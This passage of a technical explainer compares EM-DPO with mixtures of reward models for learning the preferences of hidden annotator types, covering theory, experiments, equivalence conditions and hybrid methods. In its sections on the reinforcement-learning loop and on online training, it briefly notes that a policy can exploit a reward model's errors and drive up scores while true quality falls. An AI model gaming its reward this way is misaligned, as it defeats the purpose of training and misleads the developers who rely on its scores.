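EM-DPO would compute each margin in this formula from four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected answers under policy $k$ and under the reference policy. A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, so the margin is the difference between two scores. The rest of the calculation, including Bayes' rule, is the same. For the annotator in the worked example above, suppose two reward models give margins of +0.6, +0.4, −0.2 and +0.8 for type A, and −0.3, +0.1, +0.2 and −0.5 for type B. With equal type shares, the responsibility of type A is again 0.72. The refitting step also matches, since *Distortion of AI Alignment*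 (2025) shows that substituting the implicit reward into the DPO loss gives exactly the likelihood that reward-model training maximizes.

Explicit scores remove one source of error. They are already on the scale of the Bradley-Terry model, so the developer doesn't have to multiply them by $\beta$ before computing responsibilities. $\beta$ is used only in the reinforcement-learning stage, where the developer can change it without inferring the annotator types again.

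MaxMin-RLHF uses hard assignment and no type shares, so it would assign all four of the annotator's comparisons to reward model A. A developer could instead weight each reward model's loss by the responsibilities, as EM-DPO does for its policies.

K reward models that start identical will stay identical during training, as K policies would. Randomly initializing each model's output layer makes them differ, but the first assignments of annotators to models then reflect only noise. Initially fitting each model to a single annotator is more informative. Park and colleagues do this in the DPO version of their clustering method, training each initial policy on the comparisons of one randomly chosen annotator.

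### The 2024 results with simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure with Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. They created three pairs of annotator groups with opposing instructions. In the first pair, one group preferred answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The second pair was split between concise and very informative answers, and the third between friendly and unfriendly ones.

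The single reward model's drop in minority accuracy, described earlier, comes from the first pair. The intermediate ratios show how early the drop occurs.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Three quarters of the minority's loss occurs between 1:1 and 2:1, so a group doesn't have to be tiny for a single reward model to fail it. Pooled accuracy can hide the problem. The model trained on a 10:1 mix would score about 69% on a test set with that mix, the same as the model trained on equal groups.

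Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a lower bound on this kind of error for rewards that are linear in their features. With two groups and unlimited data, the distance between the single model's parameters and those of group $u$ is at least

$$\frac{T\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $T$ is the total variation distance between the two groups' choice probabilities, $\eta_u$ is the group's share, and $D$ limits the length of the feature vectors. At 10:1, the bound is ten times larger for the minority than for the majority. The proof assumes that one reward function can reproduce the pooled choices exactly, which the film-review example showed is not always possible. The bound therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

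For the mixture, two reward models were fitted to the combined data from 60 training users, 30 from each group. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had placed every user in the correct group, and the reported results were similar for all three pairs of groups. The task was easy because the groups followed opposite instructions and were equal in size, and the developers knew there were two. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the algorithm would find a minority outnumbered ten to one, which is the case where a single reward model does worst.

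### Separate reward models and shared trunks

The simplest architecture is K complete reward models, each a language model with its own scalar output. The models can differ in every respect, but each has only part of the data from which to learn what a coherent answer looks like.

The alternative is a shared trunk, a single network that turns a prompt and an answer into a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, with K reward heads on top:

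$$r_k(x,y) = \theta_k^{\top} \phi(x,y).$$

This vector has length 4,096 in LLaMA 7B (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so ten heads add about 41,000 parameters to a network of 7 billion.

If the developer freezes the trunk, fitting a head is a logistic regression on the difference between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected answers. This problem has no inferior local optima, so a standard solver gets very close to the best solution. The maximization step is then nearly exact, and the likelihood rises at every round, as it should in EM, though the rounds together can still converge to a poor assignment of annotators. Freezing the trunk also limits the heads to distinctions already present in the features, so no head can reward humor, for example, if the trunk doesn't represent it.

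### What pooling annotators contributes

Park and colleagues add a learned map $\psi$ that compresses the $d$ features into a much smaller number $q$. They first give every annotator a separate parameter vector and fit all the vectors together with the shared map:

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i^{\top} \psi\big(\phi(x,y)\big).$$

Their clustering algorithm then freezes the map and replaces the individual vectors with one vector per cluster. It assigns each annotator to the vector that best explains their choices, which is the same assignment rule as in MaxMin-RLHF.

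A shared map reduces the number of parameters when there are many annotators. If $\psi$ is linear, the model has roughly $dq + nq$ parameters for $n$ annotators, compared with $nd$ if each annotator has a separate vector over all the features. With 1,000 annotators, 4,096 features and $q = 16$, that is about 82,000 parameters instead of 4.1 million.

Park and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much reward annotator $i$ loses because the developer had to estimate their reward function from $m$ comparisons. Without constants, logarithms of the confidence level and a regularization term, it has the form

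$$\text{loss}_i \;\lesssim\; C_i \sqrt{\frac{q \log \mathcal{N}}{n m} + \frac{q + \log n}{m}}.$$

$\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of reward functions, and $C_i$ is large when a good policy for the annotator would produce answers unlike those in the comparisons. The first term is the error from learning the shared map, and its denominator includes the number of comparisons from all annotators. The second is the error from learning the annotator's own vector, which depends on that annotator's $m$ comparisons.

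Recruiting more annotators therefore helps with the map but cannot replace asking each person more questions. In the linear case, the first term is about $q^2(d/n + 1)/m$. As $n$ grows, the $d/n$ part, which comes from handling $d$ features, disappears. The remaining $q^2/m$ falls only as $m$ grows. Park and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $\sqrt{q/m}$ in every case.

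The benefit depends on the assumption that the annotators are diverse, meaning that their vectors are spread over all $q$ dimensions. If nobody's choices depended on humor, the comparisons would contain no information about how to represent it. Without this assumption, Park and colleagues could prove only a weaker bound for each annotator, which doesn't improve as more annotators join.

In their bound for K clusters, adding clusters reduces the bias that comes from treating somewhat different people as identical, but increases the variance of the estimates. Halving the variance part of the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons per annotator, compared with four times as many for individual vectors. Park and colleagues attribute this slower rate mainly to a proof that has to hold for every possible assignment of annotators to clusters, so the difference may reflect the proof more than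 the method. The theory doesn't establish that clusters are more accurate than individual vectors. The stronger argument for clusters is that training one language model per person is rarely feasible.

### Tests with real annotators

Park and colleagues tested both the individual and the clustered versions on the Reddit TL;DR data set, in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They used the five most prolific workers, with 5,373 training comparisons each, and two clusters. One variant froze the whole language model and trained only the heads. The other froze the first 70% of the layers and trained the rest, and it was more accurate, which suggests that features from an ordinary language model are not enough to separate these workers' tastes. With Llama 3 8B, both versions of this second variant beat a single reward model by a statistically significant margin. But few annotators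 make 5,000 comparisons, and dividing five people into two clusters is a limited test of clustering.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, followed up using data from 21 workers in the same data set and GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model. They learned a vector for each worker, divided the workers into two groups by the similarity of their vectors, and trained a reward model for each group. A single reward model ranked 52.1% of the test pairs correctly, and the two group models ranked 53.2% and 52.7% correctly. Guessing would get about 50%, so these reward models had learned little about the workers' preferences.

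The similarities between workers are also weak evidence that the groups are real. With vectors of length 8, the highest cosine similarity that Shashidhar and colleagues report between two workers is 0.80. Among 21 random vectors of that length, the most similar of the 210 pairs would typically reach about the same value. Even with these two studies, no one has shown results with real annotators that come close to the perfect clustering of simulated annotators in 2024.

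### Mixture weights that depend on the prompt

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mixture formula as MoE-DPO, but with explicit reward heads in place of policies. A small router network gives head $k$ a weight $f_k(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$. As in MoE-DPO, the type is drawn separately for each comparison, so MiCRo does not use annotator identifiers.

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the choices plus $\alpha \sum_k f_k(x) \log f_k(x)$, averaged over the comparisons, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The second term is lowest when all weights are equal, which discourages the router from putting all the weight on one head. The trunk is a frozen open-source reward model with 3 billion parameters. Each head is a single linear layer, and the router has one layer of 128 units. Training took at most four hours on four GPUs.

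Shen and colleagues built their comparisons from two data sets in which answers are judged on several qualities. HelpSteer2 covers five, such as correctness and verbosity, and RPR covers nine, such as clarity, scientific rigor and humor. For each quality, they marked the answer that did better on it as the chosen one. They then mixed all the pairs and removed the quality labels, so the hidden type in this experiment is the quality being judged rather than a kind of person. They also dropped training pairs in which the same answer was better on every quality, which makes conflicting preferences more common than in ordinary data.

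The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each quality, averaged over the qualities. Shen and colleagues report the static mixture's result as a relative difference, so its figures here are calculated from that difference.

| Model | RPR | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 0.659 | 0.763 |
| Ensemble, every head trained on all comparisons | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Mixture with the same weights for every prompt | about 0.87 | about 0.80 |
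| MiCRo | 0.921 | 0.811 |

Most of the gain over a single reward comes from using even a static mixture, which here is Shen and colleagues' version of the MaxMin-RLHF approach. Prompt-dependent weights add about five percentage points to the static mixture's accuracy on RPR and one on HelpSteer2. The comparison with a single reward favors every mixture, because the evaluation uses the test labels to pick the best head for each quality. On RPR, it picks from ten heads for MiCRo, while the single reward model has only one. In use, the router has to combine the heads without the test labels. After Shen and colleagues train it on a few labeled examples in a second stage, its accuracy on RPR is 0.822.

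On RPR, one head scores 1.00 on clarity and 0.95 on scientific rigor but 0.33 on creativity, while another scores 0.90 on creativity but 0.28 on clarity and 0.21 on scientific rigor. Most of the other eight heads resemble one of these two. The single reward model favored the creative answers and scored only 0.33 on scientific rigor. In Shen and colleagues' tests, too few heads reduced accuracy, but extra heads did little harm because the router gives redundant ones low weights.

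Shen and colleagues also state a theorem that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error when the data come from a mixture. As written, the bound depends on how much the types differ in their average choice probability over pairs of answers drawn independently from the same language model. By symmetry, that average is one half for every type, so the bound adds nothing. Computing the variance across types for each pair, then averaging over pairs, fixes this. But the corrected bound applies to any predictor that doesn't know the type, including a mixture, so it measures the value of knowing who is judging, or by what standard, not the value of having more heads.

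Shen and colleagues evaluated only reward accuracy and trained no policy on the heads, so their results don't show how well the heads would guide reinforcement learning.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Once the heads are fitted, the developer freezes them and trains the policy by repeating five steps.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the current policy write an answer to each.
2. Score every answer with the K heads. With a shared trunk, one pass through the network gives all K scores.
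3. Combine the K scores into one number.
4. Subtract $\beta$ times the answer's log-ratio. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes this as the usual way to apply the KL penalty, which becomes part of the reward.
5. Update the policy with PPO, so that answers with a higher result than expected become more likely.

Suppose a film review scores 1.8 with the head for upbeat reviews and 0.4 with the head for short ones. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined score is 1.52. If the log-ratio is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, so PPO receives a reward of 1.22.

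PPO limits how far one update can move the policy. It divides the new probability of the generated text by its probability before the update, and clips this ratio so that moving it outside a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, does not improve the objective further. The KL penalty instead restricts the policy's total distance from the reference policy.

Both limits matter because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy can exploit weaknesses in the reward model. With K heads, the risk is greatest for the rarest type, whose head is trained on the fewest comparisons. Park and colleagues' theory handles estimation error by optimizing each annotator's policy against the least favorable reward function still consistent with the data. They left this precaution out of their experiments because of the computation it requires, and their clustering algorithm does not include it.

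### What the policy can optimize

The third step of the loop determines what kind of policy the developer gets. If they use one head at a time and run the loop K times, they get one policy per type, as in EM-DPO.

Optimizing against a weighted sum of the scores gives a single policy. The weights can be the estimated type shares, or the developer can set them to favor a group. *MPO* (2025) calls this multi-objective RLHF and compares it with the MaxMin-RLHF objective, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off type. For this objective, Chakraborty and colleagues estimate each type's average reward under the current policy, make a PPO update for the type with the lowest average alone, and repeat.

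Maximizing the minimum reward across types is the same as maximizing a weighted average whose weights an adversary chooses, because the average is smallest when all the weight is on the worst-off type. This is why *MPO* treats MaxMin-RLHF as the more general method. It also warns that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable under both objectives.

Park and colleagues offer a family of rules that covers the range between these objectives:

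$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1, \dots, r_n) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log\Big(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

This becomes the mean reward as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity. For an answer with rewards of 2 and 0, the result is 1 at $\alpha = 0$ and 0.57 at $\alpha = -1$.

Even when Park and colleagues' rule takes the minimum, it differs from MaxMin-RLHF because it combines the types' rewards for each answer separately, while MaxMin-RLHF compares averages over many answers. Suppose the two types' rewards are 4 and 0 for one review, 0 and 4 for another, and 1.5 each for a third. Park and colleagues' rule ranks the third review highest. Under MaxMin-RLHF, if we ignore the KL penalty, a policy that writes the first two equally often scores highest, since each type then receives 2 on average.

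Any rule based on the minimum also needs a common zero point, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 10 to every score from head A changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy for a weighted sum. But type A will then never appear to be the worst off, so MaxMin-RLHF will train only for the others. One remedy is to subtract from each head's scores their average on the reference policy's answers, so that a type's reward measures its improvement over the reference. Also dividing by the standard deviation, a common form of normalization, would erase differences in how strongly the types care.

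Finally, the developer can train a policy that takes the weights as an input. For each prompt, the training loop draws new weights, gives them to the policy and uses them to combine the scores. Changing the weights then shifts the finished policy between the types' preferences without retraining. Explicit reward heads suit this well because they can score a new answer under any weights without new human labels.

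## When the two routes give the same policies, and why they differ in practice

Under ideal conditions, both routes end with the same K policies, whether the margins come from policies or from reward models, but only if the reward-mixture route trains one policy against each reward head. MaxMin-RLHF trains a single policy for everyone, so it would give a different result even under ideal conditions.

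### The equivalence argument

The argument needs five premises.

1. Within each type, annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.
2. The reward models and the policies are equally expressive. For every reward function that a reward model can represent, the policy class contains the optimal policy. Conversely, a reward model can represent every policy's implicit reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.
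3. The comparisons cover all the relevant answers well enough to determine the margin between any two of them.
4. Every optimization is exact, including each refit in EM and the final reinforcement learning.
5. Both routes use the same reference policy, and the $\beta$ in the DPO loss equals the coefficient of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

Take any K reward functions, and let $\pi_k$ be the optimal policy for $r_k$, so that $\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}$. By premise 2, EM-DPO can represent this policy. Its implicit reward equals $r_k$ up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so every margin $\Delta_{ijk}$ is the same in both routes. The mixture likelihood depends on the rewards only through the margins, which gives

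$$\prod_{i} \sum_{k} \eta_k \prod_{j} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y^w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y^l_{ij})\big) = \prod_{i} \sum_{k} \eta_k \prod_{j} \sigma(\Delta_{ijk}).$$

Both routes therefore maximize the same function, one over rewards and the other over policies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* makes this change of variables for a single policy, and the mixture version applies it to each type separately.

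The two routes also match in every round of EM if they start from the same responsibilities and both use soft assignment. Each type's refit then minimizes the same weighted loss in both routes, and by premise 3 only one set of margins does so. Equal margins and equal type shares give equal responsibilities in the next round, and so on until EM stops, so both routes reach the same solution even if it is a poor local optimum. Reinforcement learning against $r_k$ then has exactly one optimum, the policy that EM-DPO has already trained for type $k$.

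The two routes agree whether or not Premise 1 holds. *Distortion of AI Alignment* derives its result for a mixed population, in which no single Bradley-Terry model is correct. Premise 1 ensures that the shared policy is the best one for the type. If annotators of a type choose in ways that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow, both routes lead to the same error.

Bohne and colleagues also state a policy-reward equivalence for each component of a mixture. That equivalence doesn't establish this result, because their experts all maximize the reward of the whole mixture rather than their own rewards.

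### The KL coefficient and the reference policy

Premise 5 is the easiest to satisfy, but an experimenter can break it without noticing. If reinforcement learning uses a coefficient $\lambda$ instead of $\beta$, the two optimal policies for a type satisfy

$$\pi_{\text{RL}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta/\lambda}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the difference in log-ratio between any two answers is half as large under reinforcement learning as under EM-DPO. The reinforcement learning policies would therefore look less specialized even if both routes had inferred the types equally well.

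Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition on the reference policy. For an exact optimum,

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy is sufficiently more likely to produce the rejected answer than the preferred one, the right-hand side is negative, and DPO's loss can fall while the trained policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Suppose the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular long review as a short one, and a type prefers the short one by a margin of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the short review over the long one by about 148, so the type's policy is still about seven times as likely to write the long one.

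This is a problem for types whose favorite answers the reference policy rarely generates. But the formula describes the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, so exact reinforcement learning with the same $\beta$ would give the same policy. A smaller $\beta$ helps in both routes.

### Limited models and limited data

Premise 2 fails whenever one kind of model can represent distinctions that the other cannot. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this affects ordinary RLHF and DPO with one reward function. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, and scores each final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

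| | Policy class contains the optimum | Policy class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good, sometimes better |
| Reward class does not contain it | DPO at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win; equal if the classes match |

When the policy class is too limited, RLHF still learns the correct reward and then searches for the available policy with the highest value. DPO searches for the policy whose log-ratios best predict the recorded choices, which may be a different policy. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025) shows that, in models with finitely many parameters, DPO can produce a policy that is worse than the base model or reverses the user's stated preferences. This failure is hard to anticipate because it depends on the preference data. The paper also presents a simple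 addition to the algorithm that avoids it.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is harder to represent than a reward model because it has to choose one token at a time. A reward model reads a finished review and scores it. A policy choosing the first word needs a value for each possible opening, which depends on how the reference policy would continue from there:

$$q^*(\text{opening}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

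where the average is over the reference policy's completions. If half the completions have a reward of 2 and the other half 0, the opening has a value of 1.43 at $\beta = 1$. The policy has to encode such a value for every partial answer, so a simple reward function can require a complicated policy.

Experiments to test the theory used GPT-2 Large, with a second GPT-2 Large model, trained to score harmlessness, providing the true reward. RLHF did better when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, and DPO did better when only the last block and output layer of the reward model were trained. These runs used online DPO, which gets labels for new answers during training. EM-DPO gets no new labels, so the results are better evidence for the general pattern than for how EM-DPO would perform.

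For mixtures, the architecture may therefore matter as much as the choice of route. EM-DPO should do better when the reward models are limited to K linear heads on a frozen trunk, because they can then represent fewer reward functions. If each type's policy is instead limited to a small trained adapter, explicit rewards should have the advantage. Both predictions are inferences from the single-reward theory, and nobody has tested them with hidden types.

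The two routes can give different policies when data is limited, even if both model classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, reward learning can reach an error of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. DPO does worse because its policy has to encode the token-level values, which depend on many features.

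The practical gain is probably smaller than this suggests. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that useful reward models need about 4% to 8% of their features. With 4,096 features and 5% of them in use, $k \log d$ is about 1,700, so the error would fall by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring constants. Achieving this reduction also requires an estimator that searches over subsets of features, which ordinary reward-model training does not do. The guaranteed error of the computationally efficient alternative falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. DPO's lower bound applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and in that range the efficient method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's.

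Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set of answers that annotators compared for quality and safety. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward models ranked answers better than DPO's implicit rewards did, on both quality and safety.

### How well implicit and explicit rewards generalize

A model can fit its training comparisons well and still rank new answers poorly. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*) trained explicit reward models and DPO policies from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three preference data sets. They then tested each model on held-out comparisons from the same data set and on five other data sets.

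On the same data set, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is practically a tie. On the other data sets, it was more accurate in more than 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. In separate tests with Gemma-2B, the implicit reward also did worse when only the prompts or only the source of the answers changed.

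Lin and colleagues trained the two kinds of model with different learning rates and numbers of epochs, which could explain part of the gap. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, made a closer comparison by training both kinds of reward from the same language model, with the same data and loss function. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeated each run with three random seeds, and trained on UltraFeedback, a data set of general instructions and answers.

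Explicit rewards usually did better than implicit rewards on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. They were more robust when Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers or translated them into another language. On two mathematics data sets and one programming data set, however, implicit rewards did about as well or better. The clearest advantage of explicit rewards is therefore with answers that express familiar content in different words.

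Razin and colleagues attribute this to how each reward changes during training. An explicit reward is a linear function of the model's hidden representation of the whole answer, so raising it for one answer tends to raise it for others with similar representations, including paraphrases. An implicit reward is a log-probability of particular tokens. Training a policy to favor "a delightful film" raises the probability of those words, but may leave "a lovely movie" unchanged or make it less likely. The implicit reward therefore depends more on superficial features of the wording.

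An implicit reward can recognize correct answers even when its policy never generates them. This counts against an older explanation that implicit rewards are less accurate because the same model has to generate good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested that explanation by training Pythia-1B, a small language model, to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, and are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit reward, although its policy never generated a correct cycle.

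They also proved that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin $\delta$ without raising the probability of a correct answer by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in 10 billion attempts, the trained policy might still find one only once in about 450,000.

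### Offline comparisons and online answers

EM-DPO trains offline on a fixed set of answers, while the reward-mixture route generates new answers during reinforcement learning. This difference matters when premise 3 fails and the comparisons leave some answers out.

Suppose annotators prefer review A to review B, and nobody has compared either with review C. The reference policy gives the three reviews probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One trained policy gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.15, 0.05 and 0.8. Both make A three times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. Their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.10 and 0.86. Reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to the policy's own answers, so it penalizes the second policy for writing C so often. A high enough score for C from the reward model would offset that penalty.

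The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a theorem by Song and colleagues on this difference. To guarantee the optimal policy, offline methods such as DPO need comparisons that cover the answers any candidate policy might produce, whereas for online reinforcement learning it is enough to cover the answers the optimal policy produces.

EM-DPO can infer the annotator types correctly and still learn the wrong policies. The two policies in the example have the same margin between A and B, so they give annotators the same responsibilities, yet one writes review C 80% of the time. Comparing the inferred types with the true ones wouldn't reveal this problem. Neither would the margins and accuracies that Chidambaram and colleagues report, because those also use existing answers. Detecting it would require generating new answers and either having people judge them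 or scoring them in a simulation with known rewards.

Online training has its own weakness, since a reward model rather than an annotator scores new answers. According to Raheja and Pochhi, when the policy is optimized too hard, the reward model's score usually keeps rising as the policy moves away from the reference, while the true quality rises and then falls. The policy has found answers that the reward model scores too highly. DPO does not search for such answers, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that it can overfit more easily, because nothing in it actively enforces the KL constraint before training reaches the optimum.

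Experiments with a single reward function have produced mixed results on whether RLHF or DPO performs better. Shi and colleagues cite two studies that favor RLHF. Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that it can beat DPO on Tulu 2 models when the reward model is good, and Xu and colleagues (2024) found it stronger on safety and programming tasks with a perfect reward signal. In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could beat PPO, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a weak reward model that started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs.

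If that explanation is right, the results are consistent with each other, and RLHF's advantage depends on the quality of the reward. The perfect-reward experiments are therefore a poor guide for annotator types. A program can be checked by running its tests, but there is no such check for whether a type likes a review, so a mixture has to estimate all K rewards from choices.

Premise 4 fails in both routes. Chidambaram and colleagues trained each policy for only one epoch per EM round, so their refits were inexact. The reward-mixture route can refit linear heads almost exactly, but it then has to optimize its policies with PPO, which Raheja and Pochhi describe as unstable and sensitive to its settings.

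### What these differences mean for hidden types

The experiments on generalization measured one reward function at a time and did not compute responsibilities, so we can only infer how their results apply to hidden types. The formulas still show how large the effects could be.

Less accurate implicit rewards could make it harder to tell which type an annotator belongs to. Suppose an annotator makes eight choices, and the policy for their own type gives each choice a probability of 0.65, while the other type's policy gives it 0.45. If the two types are equally common, the annotator's responsibility for the correct type (its posterior probability) is 95%. If less accurate implicit rewards change the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.50, it falls to 81%. The effect is more serious for a rare type. If the annotator's type makes up 10% of the population, the same change lowers the responsibility from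 68% to 32%, so most of the annotator's weight goes to the wrong policy.

Overfitting could have the opposite effect and make the responsibilities too certain. The expectation step uses comparisons that the policies have already trained on. A policy that has memorized the wording of an annotator's chosen answers will predict those choices well, even if the annotator belongs to another type. The annotator's responsibility for that policy then rises, so the same comparisons get more weight in the policy's next round of training. Reward models can overfit too, but a linear head on a frozen trunk has far fewer parameters to memorize answers with. In either route, a developer could detect the problem by holding out some of each annotator's comparisons and checking whether they indicate the same type as the rest.

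Wrong responsibilities also send data to the wrong model, which hurts small types most. Suppose there are 900 annotators of one type and 100 of another, and EM assigns a tenth of each group to the wrong type. The majority's model then trains on 810 annotators of its own type and 10 of the other, while the minority's model trains on 90 of each. If EM misassigns a fifth of each group, the minority's model trains on 80 annotators of its own type and 180 of the other.

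In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, a similar imbalance reduced a single reward model's accuracy for the outnumbered group to about chance. Nobody has measured the effect on EM-DPO's policies. The same errors would harm the reward-mixture route, but its developer can inspect and refit the reward models before training any policy. In EM-DPO, the wrong comparisons have already changed the language model, and the change can persist unless each round restarts from the reference policy.

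Small types are also harder to learn in EM-DPO, because a type's few comparisons have to train a whole policy. In the GlobalOpinionQA experiment, the British users made about 7,200 training comparisons, within the range of 1,000 to 9,000 that Shi and colleagues studied. A type with a 5% share would have 2,400. The results from PKU-SafeRLHF suggest that explicit rewards would rank answers better with so little data, but those results come from one population with no hidden types.

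EM-DPO's accuracy gain for Britain suggests that small types can still benefit from it, but that test reworded only the questions. Applying Razin and colleagues' test for reliance on wording would require paraphrasing the answers as well.

In the reward-mixture route, a small annotator type's comparisons only need to train a reward head. The policy can then learn from as many answers as the developer has the compute to generate. But more answers don't correct a poor reward head, and they give the policy more opportunities to exploit the head's errors.

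### Hybrid methods

The equivalence also lets a developer switch routes after inferring the annotator types. Both routes compute responsibilities (the probability that each annotator belongs to each type), so the developer can use the responsibilities from one route to train the final policies with the other.

One hybrid fits K reward heads by EM and then runs DPO once for each type, weighting every comparison by the annotator's responsibility. This avoids reinforcement learning and keeps the language models out of the EM loop, but it still depends, as DPO does, on the answers in the data set. Chidambaram and colleagues' K-means baseline, which similarly runs DPO after clustering, was almost as accurate as EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA.

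The reward heads can also label new training data. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates answers to new prompts, a reward model labels which are better, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2B for a single population. They measured how often judges preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, after correcting for answer length.

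| Training stage | Explicit reward labels | Implicit reward labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| After ordinary DPO | 10.09% | 10.09% |
| After one further round | 13.56% | 11.02% |
| After two further rounds | 13.86% | 11.13% |

The explicit labels gave more than three times the improvement over ordinary DPO. When the types are hidden, each reward head could label answers for its own type's policy. The gain makes this worth trying, but it does not show that a head trained on a small type's comparisons would be accurate enough.

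The opposite hybrid infers types with EM-DPO and then uses reinforcement learning. The developer can use EM-DPO's responsibilities to fit explicit reward models and train a policy against each. Using the implicit rewards directly would gain nothing if the aim is one policy per type, because the optimal policy for the implicit reward of $\pi_k$, with the same $\beta$ and reference policy, is $\pi_k$ itself. Implicit rewards become useful when the objective changes, for example when the developer wants a single policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the types' rewards.

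A smaller change would keep EM-DPO and add an online KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi describe a single-policy version called HyPO, which combines the DPO loss on existing comparisons with a KL penalty on newly generated answers. Using it for each annotator type would discourage the policies from moving probability to answers that nobody compared, without needing explicit rewards. But each policy would have to generate text during training, which removes part of DPO's practical advantage.

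### The missing direct comparison

No published experiment appears to train policies by both routes on the same annotators and compare the results. Chidambaram et al. and Bohne et al. compare their methods only with other forms of DPO, and Shen et al. trained no policies. Chidambaram et al.'s theoretical argument for EM-DPO over MaxMin-RLHF concerns soft and hard assignment, so it is not evidence that implicit rewards identify types better.

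A fair test could simulate annotators with known types and reward functions, and use the same base model, number of types and KL coefficient throughout. It would need four versions, to cover each combination of inferring the types with policies or reward models and training the final policies with DPO or PPO. Comparing the responsibilities with the true types would show whether policies or reward models cluster annotators better. Scoring newly generated answers with the true rewards, minus the KL penalty, would show whether DPO or PPO trains better policies. Changing the size of the smallest type would test whether explicit rewards keep their advantage on small data sets when the annotators' types are hidden.

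## Whether the comparisons can reveal the types

Both routes maximize the same likelihood. If two different populations of annotators give every possible record of choices the same probability, fitting K policies or K reward models cannot show which population produced the data. Statisticians then say that the types are not identified, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

### One binary choice per person

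Chidambaram and colleagues study this limit for rewards that are linear in known features, $r(x,y) = b^\top \phi(x,y)$, where the vector $b$ describes how much a person values each feature. Let $v$ be the first answer's features minus the second's. A person then chooses the first answer with probability $\sigma(b^\top v)$.

Suppose half the population has the vector $b$ and the other half has its exact opposite, $-b$. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$,

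$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(b^\top v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-b^\top v) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every pair of answers. A population in which everyone is indifferent gives the same result, and so does an even split between any other vector and its opposite. If each person makes only one comparison, these populations produce identical data.

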